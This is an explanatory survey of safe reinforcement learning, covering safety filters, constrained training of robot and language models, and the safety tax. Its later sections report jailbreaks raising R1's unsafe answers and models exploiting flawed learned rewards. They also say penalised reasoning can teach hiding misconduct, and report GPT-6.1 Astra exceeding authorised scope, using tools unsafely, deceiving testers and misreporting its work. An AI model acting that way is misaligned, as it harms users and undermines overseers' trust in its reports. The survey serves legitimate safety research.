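The value of 16 for waiting is correct only if the robot can then move to V. Other values in the table also depend on V being open, so moving the shield to an earlier point doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the shield also closed the door from S to A. The table gives −1 + 16 = 15 for waiting at S, which is more than it gives for the other door, so the robot would wait at S. If it couldn't wait, it would start along the long route, but at the first position the table gives 13 for going on and 15 for turning back, so it would turn back. The shield would have to forbid that too, and would then be choosing the robot's route in place of the policy.

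A frozen policy that keeps some randomness can escape by chance. Suppose the robot can't wait, and it takes the long route with probability 0.1 whenever it is at S. On average, it first makes nine wasted trips to A, each taking two moves. If it then stays on the long route, its average return without a time limit is 12 − 18 = −6.

If the robot instead keeps learning from its proposed moves with the same shield in place, its return recovers from −20 to 12, in line with the perfect-filter theorem.

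### A drone filtered in training or only in flight

Few filters close off a route so completely. Filters more often change an action slightly, and the loss is smaller. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured this loss on a small quadrotor drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so a policy that followed the path perfectly would break the rule.

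The researchers trained the policies with PPO and used a predictive filter, which in simulation planned 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. They trained some policies without the filter and added it only for testing. They trained others with the filter on, added a reward penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and started every episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The table shows how much more return the policies trained with the filter earned than those trained without it, when all of them flew with the filter on.

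| Training without the filter | Gain from training behind it, simulation | Gain, real drone |
|---|---|---|
| On task reward alone | Up to 7.3% | Up to 20% |
| With a penalty for breaking the rule | Up to 2.0% | Up to 1.5% |

The policies trained without the filter earned less reward and flew less smoothly once it was on. When a policy keeps issuing commands that would exceed a limit and the filter keeps correcting them, the drone jerks, which engineers call chattering. Compared with training on task reward alone, training with the filter on reduced the rate of change of the drone's commands by up to 75% in simulation and 35% on the real drone.

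The penalised policies in the second row of the table were trained with the constraint but without the filter, and they lost very little performance when the filter was added. In these results, at least, a frozen policy loses performance mainly because it steers toward states the filter blocks, which matters when choosing a policy to freeze.

Even with the penalty weight that led to the fewest violations, the penalised policies broke the rule on 67% of their training steps in simulation, compared with 0.22% for policies trained with the safety filter. Some violations remained with the filter because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allowed it to exceed the limits slightly when it could find no other plan. The filter made each training step about five times slower in simulation, but agents that trained with it and with safe starting states still reached 80% of their final return ten times faster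 than with standard training.

Every policy broke the rule when the researchers removed the filter, so the owner has to leave it on. The results show how much a frozen policy loses, but not how much extra training it would need to make up the loss, because the filtered agents trained behind the filter from the beginning.

### Resuming training with a cost

A policy that resumes training has to stop doing what it learned before, and it may cause a lot of harm in the meantime. In the earlier CPO example, the robot needed about 13 updates to cut its use of the short route from 90% of trips to 10%. If each update used 100 trips, the robot would break about 700 objects during those updates. The owner can avoid this harm by retraining in simulation or behind a shield, or she can try to shorten the retraining by making better use of what she already has.

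Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, use the old policy as a guide for a new one, even if the old policy breaks the constraint. Their algorithm, SPACE, has three steps per iteration:

1. Change the new policy slightly to increase its expected return.
2. Move it to the nearest policy inside a region around the old policy.
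3. Move it to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the budget.

The region in step 2 starts small. If the cost has risen or the return has fallen since the previous iteration, SPACE enlarges the region by an amount that depends on the squared difference between the current cost and the budget. Without this rule, there might be no policy that satisfies both step 2 and step 3. Suppose the old policy takes the short route with probability 0.99 and the budget allows at most 0.1. The KL divergence between the old policy and one that takes the short route with probability 0.1 is about 3.8, so a region smaller than that contains no policy that meets the budget.

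The new policy needs only the old policy's action probabilities, not its parameters, so the new one can use a different kind of network.

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five tasks, including controlling traffic lights that could stay red for at most seven seconds and driving a racing car that could brake at most five times. In the racing task, the old policy came from recordings of a human driver and earned very little reward. SPACE stayed close to it at first and later moved away. Over the five tasks, SPACE averaged a tenth of the violations and 40% more reward compared with the other methods, most of which added a reward for imitating the old policy. In the traffic-light task, SPACE earned less than some of them, but those methods violated the constraint. In a task where a robot had to run in a circle, adjusting the size of the region around the old policy earned 2.3 times as much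 reward as keeping it fixed.

The theory behind SPACE is weaker than these results. Its convergence proof covers a simplified problem and shows only that the method reaches a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one. The rule for enlarging the region also doesn't guarantee that the region will ever contain the best policy.

### Carrying a safety critic to a new task

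The owner may also have a record of past accidents, perhaps from a simulator or a padded test room. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use such experience to train a safety critic that later protects the agent while it learns something new. Their method, SQRL, needs only a signal I(s) that is 1 when a failure has happened and 0 otherwise. The critic satisfies

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γE[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

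so it estimates the chance of a future failure, with less weight on failures further away.

The estimate depends on how the agent will choose its later actions a′. For the robot with γ = 0.9, moving from A to V has a risk of 0.9. If the estimate is based on the task-only policy, moving from S to A has a risk of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though a shielded robot at A can't break anything. SQRL avoids this overestimate by training the critic on a policy that the critic already restricts, so the move from S to A has a risk of 0.

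On the new task, the agent samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and uses its policy to choose among the rest. If all of them exceed the threshold, it takes the least risky one. Meanwhile, it continues to learn from the new task's reward, with an added term that discourages sampling risky actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried this in three simulations. A four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4, and fell in about 5% of episodes while learning. It fell about three times as often without the critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between pools of lava, the agent fell into the lava only 1% of the time. As intended, it went round the lava when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. A robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any other method,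 but turned it better without the critic.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during the new training stays within the risk threshold, but only under assumptions that they did not make in their experiments. They assume that the critic is exact, that its training data covers every state and action the agent will meet later, and that every safe state offers a safe action. They also assume that each action either has no chance of causing an immediate failure or has a chance above the threshold. Coverage is a particular worry for our purposes, because SQRL adapts a policy that was trained together with its critic, whereas a policy trained without the critic may reach states that are missing from the critic's training data.

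### A second policy that corrects the first

SQRL changes the policy that does the task, while Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) adds another policy used only to get out of danger. A safety critic trained on earlier demonstrations estimates the risk, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the risk exceeds a threshold the designer sets, according to *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022).

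This division of labour is attractive because neither policy has to balance the task against safety. But if the task policy is frozen, the robot can keep returning to A. Each time, the recovery policy takes over and drives it back to S, where the danger is past and the task policy regains control. The task policy has to learn from these interruptions before the robot can finish its errand.

In SEditor, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, the second policy adjusts every action instead of switching in and out. The task policy proposes an action â, the editor sees the state and the proposal and outputs a change Δa, and the robot executes â + 2Δa, cut off at the limits of the allowed range. Because of the factor of 2, the editor can replace any proposal completely. The editor learns to maximise

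−max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)) + λQ_c(s, a)

where a is the executed action, Q is the expected task return, Q_c is minus the expected future cost, and λ is a multiplier of the kind used in constrained reinforcement learning. The first term makes the editor prefer changes that do little damage to the task. Unlike a rule that looks for the closest action, it takes account of the fact that a small change in steering can matter a great deal.

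Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 tasks from Safety Gym with a limit of one violation in 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of what the original benchmark allowed, and on two car-racing tasks. They scored each method by its task performance relative to an unconstrained agent, and reduced the score in proportion if the method exceeded the limit. SEditor averaged 1.10, so it was often better at the task than the unconstrained agent. A single policy with twice as many parameters and a multiplier averaged 0.67, and PPO with a multiplier averaged 0.04. On some tasks, SEditor caused up to 200 times fewer violations than the unconstrained agent with a similar success rate. Yu and colleagues suggest that the editor helps exploration because it steers the agent past an obstacle, whereas a penalty would teach the agent to stay away.

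Both policies in these experiments were trained from scratch. Yu and colleagues point out that an existing task policy could serve as a starting point but could not stay frozen, because the editor changes the effects of its actions and therefore which actions are best. If the robot's table stays frozen, for example, replacing the move to V with waiting loses 17 − 16 = 1, while replacing it with going back loses 2, so the editor makes the robot wait. Even if the values were up to date, the editor's objective would not lead it to send the robot through the other door at S. The objective penalises lowering the task return but does not reward raising it, and neither door leads to any harm once the editor blocks V.

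### Learned filters for any task policy

More recent work tries to build a filter that works with any policy. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate agent only to stay safe, without a model of the system. The filter allows a proposed action if the safety agent's Q-value for it is above a threshold. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest safety Q-value.

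The hard part is choosing rewards that separate safe states from those where an accident has become inevitable. A fixed penalty for accidents doesn't always do this. Suppose the agent receives a reward close to 1 at each safe step, γ is 0.99 and the penalty for an accident is 100. If an accident is inevitable but 200 steps away, the discounted rewards before it add up to nearly 87, while the discounted penalty is only about 13, so the state has a positive value and looks safe. Sue and colleagues make the penalty grow with time as 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which exactly cancels the discounting. The discounted penalty is then 100 whenever the accident happens, and the state's value is about −13.

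Sue and colleagues prove that if the values are exact and the threshold is 0, a system that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe region. Learned values are never exact, so the proof does not apply in practice, and the owner instead raises the threshold until the filter is cautious enough. Sue and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated systems and on a soft robotic limb, whose motion is hard to model. Because the safety agent learns separately, the owner can replace the task policy without retraining the filter. But the proof does not show that the new policy can still do its task when the filter intervenes.

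### An add-on filter for robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are now the most demanding test of these retrofits. A VLA model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs a robot's movements. These models are expensive to train, and their owners often want to use them as they are. Most learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they are not strictly policies trained only on task reward. A model may pick up some caution from careful demonstrators, but the demonstrations may contain no obstacles.

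*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter called AEGIS to a frozen model. A separate vision-language model first identifies the object in the scene most likely to get in the way. Depth cameras locate the object, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter then uses a control barrier function and projection to keep the gripper, which has its own ellipsoid, from hitting the object. The calculation takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the time the robot needs for each decision.

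SafeLIBERO, built to test the method, adds obstacles to 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target object (level 1) and one with the obstacle in the robot's path (level 2). The frozen model was π0.5, which was trained by imitation.

| Model and permitted movements | Episodes without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, moving and turning the gripper | 17.1% | 57.8% |
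| The same with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| π0.5, moving the gripper only | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| The same with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |

Here the filter improved task performance as well as safety, the reverse of what happened to the robot at A. According to Hu and colleagues, this is because collisions often ruined the task, for example when the arm knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target object. With the full range of movements, though, success in the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

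Hu and colleagues also observed the frozen-policy problem. The filter sometimes lifted the arm over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the model's training data, and the arm then moved erratically and never got back to its goal. Unlike the arm, the robot at A is in a familiar place, but its values for that place are outdated. In both cases, the policy has no useful response to what the filter has done.

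The guarantee of no collisions holds only if the vision system identifies the right obstacle and both ellipsoids completely enclose the real objects. It covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something. When the robot could use its full range of movements, it still collided with something in almost a third of the episodes, so these conditions often failed.

### Retraining robot models with a cost

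SafeVLA (Zhang et al., 2025) continues training a VLA model with reinforcement learning while limiting its expected cost. *SafeDojo* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and other institutions, introduces a method of the same name and compares it with SafeVLA, AEGIS and training on task reward alone. All of them start from the same OpenVLA-OFT model, which had learned by imitating collision-free demonstrations of the SafeLIBERO tasks. Two of the reward-only methods, WMPO and WoVR, train inside a learned video simulator.

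The table gives averages for the version with obstacles near the target. Safe success means finishing the task without a collision, and the last column is safe success divided by task success.

| Method | Training after imitation | Task success | Safe success | Share of successes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 52.1% | 39.0% | 75% |
| AEGIS | None, with a filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 88% |
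| PPO | Task reward | 54.1% | 39.9% | 74% |
| WMPO | Task reward, in a video simulator | 60.6% | 44.9% | 74% |
| WoVR | Task reward, in a video simulator | 50.6% | 37.6% | 74% |
| SafeVLA | Task reward and cost | 54.3% | 45.0% | 83% |
| SafeDojo | Task reward and cost, in a video simulator | 64.5% | 53.3% | 83% |

The comparison between SafeVLA and PPO is the most relevant here, because both use reinforcement learning from the same starting point and only SafeVLA has a safety cost. Their average task success was almost identical, and SafeVLA's rate of safe success was about 5 percentage points higher. In the longest tasks, however, SafeVLA succeeded 38% of the time and PPO 49%.

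The last column gives the share of successes that were collision-free, which measures care separately from skill. This share was about three quarters after imitation and stayed there after training on task reward alone, even when the robot became much better at the task. Adding a cost raised it to 83% in both methods that used one, SafeDojo and SafeVLA. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA therefore comes from finishing more tasks, not from finishing them more carefully. When the obstacles stood in the robot's path, a situation that none of the methods had trained on, safe success was nearly identical, at 49.6% for SafeDojo and 49.5% for SafeVLA.

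AEGIS's successful episodes were the most careful, but it had by far the fewest of them, which contradicts the improvement that Hu and colleagues reported. A plausible but untested explanation is that the two tests used different base models. π0.5 collided with something in more than four fifths of its episodes, so the filter could prevent many ruined tasks. OpenVLA-OFT had already learned from collision-free demonstrations, so it had less to gain, and each correction could still push it into unfamiliar positions. Developers of a competing method also ran the second test, which may not show the filter at its best. The safest conclusion is that a filter's effect on one frozen model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

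SafeDojo trains the policy in a simulator instead of on a real robot. The simulator predicts the video frames that would follow a series of movements. One network then judges whether the task has succeeded, and another estimates the chance of contact at each step. The method generates 16 attempts at a time, favours those with more task reward and less risk than the others, and adjusts a multiplier to keep the average risk of each attempt's 16 most dangerous steps below 0.2. To teach the simulator what collisions look like, the researchers supplied 1,500 simulated recordings, half of them with collisions, for each group of four tasks. On a real arm, the method had the highest average task success (76%) and safe success (70%) over five tasks, but there were few trials.

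The adjustable multiplier behaves much like a hand-set penalty weight here. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, and with an estimated risk of 0.1 each update lowers the multiplier by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the starting value has a large effect. In one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The final policy's estimated risk was about 0.1, well within the budget, but *SafeDojo* cautions that this doesn't show that the real robot meets the original cost limit.

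In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) try to avoid a constant trade-off between reward and cost. They train a safety critic to approximate the kind of safety value function described earlier. If the critic rates the policy's usual action in a state as safe, the policy learns from task reward alone. Otherwise, it ignores task reward and learns to choose an action with a higher safety value. In our robot's case, the updates at A would push the policy away from V. The updates at S would still use only task reward, but once the robot has stopped driving through V, going to A is no longer worthwhile, so the robot learns from task reward to take the long route.

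The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image, and labelling images by hand would take too long. Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model score each image on factors such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A person or simulator only has to report whether anything unsafe happened during the episode, and a simple statistical model uses these reports to calibrate the scores.

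Across five navigation and manipulation environments, ShieldVLA's cumulative cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. ShieldVLA runs without a shield after training. This saves computation and avoids situations where a filter would leave the policy stuck, but safety then depends entirely on what the policy has learned, and Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that both the critic and the image scores contain errors. Anyone who needs a strict guarantee would still have to add a filter, preferably before retraining ends so that the policy can adapt to it.

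## Language models trained on task reward

Many language models, like the robot models in the last section, first learn by imitation, in this case by predicting human text, and then train on a task reward. The tasks are usually problems in mathematics or programming, because a program can check the answers. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its simplest form, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0, so two correct solutions get the same reward even if one contains an insult.

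### Tokens, answers and costs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model, which gives a probability for every possible next token. An episode is one complete answer, and the reward usually arrives with its last token. When the model works as an agent, some of its tokens form commands, and the state also includes the output of those commands.

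The cost can record two kinds of harm. One is a harmful answer to a harmful request, such as instructions for making a weapon. The other is harm done during a legitimate task, such as using someone's account without permission.

The indifference argument applies directly to harm done during a task, because overstepping can help the agent finish. It applies less directly to harmful requests, since a set of mathematics problems contains none and the model neither gains nor loses reward by refusing them. If such training changes how often the model refuses, it does so indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the mathematics and the refusals.

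### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first, R1-Zero, is a nearly pure case of training on task reward. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, which had only been trained to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers. R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The two rewards had equal weight, and neither measured safety.

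The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers at a time, and each answer received an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely. A penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model discourages large changes, but its weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty therefore limited the model's rate of change more than its total change.

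R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the reward penalized neither problem. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

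R1 started from the same base model and went through four stages:

1. It imitated several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It trained on checkable problems, with the added language reward.
3. It imitated a larger set of examples, which also covered other tasks such as writing.
4. It trained on checkable problems again, with rewards for helpfulness and safety during the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

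The safety reward came from a network that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts, with answers labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. This network rated the whole response, including the reasoning, while a separate network rated only the final answer for helpfulness. Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and responses to it received only the corresponding reward. DeepSeek therefore didn't have to choose a penalty weight for each answer, but on a safety prompt, a bare refusal received as much reward as an informative answer with the same safety rating.

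DeepSeek kept this part of the training short because the model began to exploit errors in the learned rewards. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

### Safety tests of R1

DeepSeek compared R1 with V3, its ordinary chat model, which has the same base model as R1 but didn't get the long reasoning training. The tests included six public benchmarks and DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 questions. DeepSeek also combined its questions with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to bypass a model's safety training.

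| Test | V3 | R1 | R1 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score on six benchmarks | 91.5 | 85.9 | 95.0 |
| Safety score on HarmBench, one of the six | 67.0 | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's questions | 17.6% | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe answers with jailbreaks | 36.4% | 85.9% | 4.3% |

R1 was less safe than V3 in every row of the table, and jailbreaks made the difference much larger. DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. The reasoning text also lowered the score, which rose to 58 when the test excluded that text.

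These results don't show how much of the difference comes from task reward, because R1 and V3 share a base model but differ in all their later training. A comparison with R1-Zero would help, but DeepSeek's safety tables don't include it.

The filter in the last column resembles a shield around a frozen policy, except that it acts after the model has answered. It checks the user's message for risky keywords and, if it finds any, has V3 review the conversation against a list of rules and decide whether to retract the answer. This works well but blocks a lot. With jailbreaks, the filtered R1 rejected 87.3% of questions. People who download R1 and run it themselves don't get the filter. The filter also explains the claim in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model does exceptionally well on questions about crime. In that category, 6.6% of R1's answers were unsafe with the filter and 28.9% without it, compared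 with 17.3% for V3.

### Safe RLHF

DeepSeek treated safety as another part of the reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead treats it as a constraint. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and a network learns to predict their preferences. The task reward is a learned estimate of helpfulness, so no program can check it.

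In ordinary RLHF, people give a single overall preference, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm when one answer is a detailed guide to committing a crime and the other is a refusal. Dai and colleagues ask workers for separate judgments. They first label each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced this way of labelling, found no significant correlation between the learned helpfulness reward and the safety label, so helpfulness alone is a poor guide to harm.

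The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model C. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. A cost of 2 means there is about an 88% chance that people would judge the answer more harmful than a borderline one.

Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues consider this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

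maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and raising d makes the constraint stricter. This is a CMDP, but unlike the costs in the earlier examples, these can be negative, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. With d = 0, three answers with a cost of −2 make room for a fourth with a cost of 5, because the average is −0.25.

The method adjusts a multiplier λ during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images as input, divides the combined objective by 1 + λ to keep its scale steady. Reward and cost then have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has 90% of the weight at λ = 9.

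Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave both harmless and harmful answers. From the second round, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. Their judgment is stronger evidence than a lower score from the cost model, because the language model is trained to lower that score and could do so by exploiting the cost model's errors. The method also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed penalty weight did.

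Later methods change the constraint or how they enforce it. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method keeps the model frozen and balances reward and cost during generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

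### Does reasoning training weaken safety training?

Dai and colleagues' model had a cost signal throughout its reinforcement learning, but developers often take a chat model that has already had safety training and train it further on reasoning alone. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models based on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful questions in a BeaverTails test set, compared with 60.4%, 50.7% and 29.5% for the reasoning models.

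All three had learned to reason by imitating written solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that reinforcement learning on checkable answers is different. Their argument divides a model's possible answers into reasoning paths. If path r has a success probability g(r), the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model chooses paths with probability

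π*(r) ∝ π_original(r) · exp(g(r)/β)

Training therefore makes successful paths more likely. If a path's success is statistically independent of its safety, this does not change the average safety.

However, even a small dependence can have a large effect. Suppose a model takes a careful path half the time and a hasty path the other half. Its answers are safe 90% of the time on the careful path and 50% of the time on the hasty one, or 70% overall. If the hasty path succeeds just one percentage point more often and β is 0.001, as it was for R1-Zero, the hasty path's weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large. The optimal policy then almost always takes the hasty path, and safety falls to about 50%. Cho and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on this kind of change, but in this example the limit is 1, which allows any change. Real training usually stops well before the optimum, so the effect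 would be smaller.

Independence is plausible for harmful requests, because a mathematics checker would give every answer to them a reward of 0. But the theorem finds the best policy for each prompt separately, while a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts. Only experiments can show whether training on mathematics changes the answers to harmful requests.

Cho and colleagues tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after further training. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, reinforcement learning changed the average score by −0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006). Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 0.828.

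These averages combine models that had safety training with models that had little or none. The table separates them and gives the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails, by far the largest of the five sets.

| Original model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
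| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

The large improvements are in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests to begin with. Both chat models became more harmful after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the increase for the larger one is too large to attribute to chance. The larger model's results on the four smaller sets hardly changed.

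The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Imitating written solutions seriously damages safety training, as both studies found for the same model, s1.1. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does much less damage, but an average change near zero doesn't show that it does none. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early, so their results may not apply to longer training like R1-Zero's.

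A reasoning model can also be very safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. These three differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning, so their ranking doesn't show that reasoning made them safe. The paper also found that later training and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, can make safety worse.

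### The safety tax

Developers can restore refusals with more safety training, but this may make the model worse at reasoning. Huang and colleagues call this loss a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after, or zero if there is no drop.

Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax on s1.1 with two sets of 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, the model's reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about why it should refuse. The reasoning scores below are averages over three mathematics and science benchmarks.

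| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it made the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. This is likely because all 1,000 examples trained the model to stop thinking after one sentence, and none showed long reasoning on ordinary problems. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 7 points and left the model more harmful than the original.

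The size of the tax varied with the model. A model distilled from R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because SafeChain's examples also came from an R1 model and so resembled the model's own output. Another reasoning model, LIMO, lost 8 points after the same training, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

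Huang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning for the safety training, and they caution that reinforcement learning might have different effects. R1 provides some evidence that it does. Just before its final training stage, R1 scored 78.1% on the 2024 AIME and 95.4% on MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark. After that stage, which added the safety reward, it scored 79.8% and 97.3%. The stage also continued to reward reasoning, so the gains could hide a small loss in reasoning ability from the safety reward. But the combined result matters most to a developer, and both scores improved.

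Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RealSafe-R1, which uses filtered safety examples from an existing reasoning model, and RPSA, which during safety training freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* first uses imitation to teach the model to reason about safety, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with several checkable rewards.

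*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, and reports that a slight loss remained even with the remedies. But defining the loss as inevitable doesn't establish that it is. Huang and colleagues' results show that carelessly chosen examples make the tax very large. R1's final stage suggests that training on both goals at once can keep it small.

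### Rewarding compliance or teaching the rules

A developer can train a model to follow safety rules without showing it the rules. *AlphaAlign* (2025) does this with a program that detects whether an answer is a refusal. Each training prompt is labeled harmful or harmless, and the safety reward depends on whether the model's response matches the label. The model writes reasoning before it answers but gets no examples of how to reason about safety. R1's training was similar, since the guidelines determined the labels and the model received only a rating.

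A language model trained on task reward has to infer when to refuse from the pattern of rewards. If every harmful prompt in training mentions weapons, for example, refusing whenever weapons come up would earn as much reward as learning the intended rule, but the model would then also refuse harmless history questions about weapons.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, first trains a model on examples in which the reasoning refers to the text of a safety policy. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which another model with access to the policy evaluates the answers. This training is meant to let the model recall the relevant rules without having them in the prompt. In the terms used earlier, the rules are unobserved when the model answers, but training has given it a way to represent them.

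Comparing the DirectRefusal and SafeChain results gives a rough measure of the effect of including reasons in training examples. Neither dataset teaches a written policy, but SafeChain's examples explain why a request is illegal or dangerous, while DirectRefusal's contain only the decision. s1.1 kept 24 more points of reasoning accuracy when trained on SafeChain than on DirectRefusal, but its rate of harmful answers was 30 points higher. We can't attribute all of this difference to the explanations, because SafeChain's examples are also much longer and closer to how s1.1 already reasoned.

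Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, but penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach the model to hide those signs and continue the misconduct.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Most of the tests above measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. By late 2026, OpenAI's more pressing problem was what its agents did during legitimate tasks, as in the Hugging Face incident in July. On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

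In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. But it had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

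A reward for completing tasks would produce this tension. An agent that uses a tool without permission may finish a task that a more cautious agent leaves incomplete while waiting for an answer. Success and safety are then no longer independent, as they might be when a model trained on mathematics receives a harmful request. By Cho and colleagues' formula, training would favour overstepping. The robot faces the same tension when it moves from A to V. But this is only a possible explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra's decline. The press reports describe the test results without giving any rates, and OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause.

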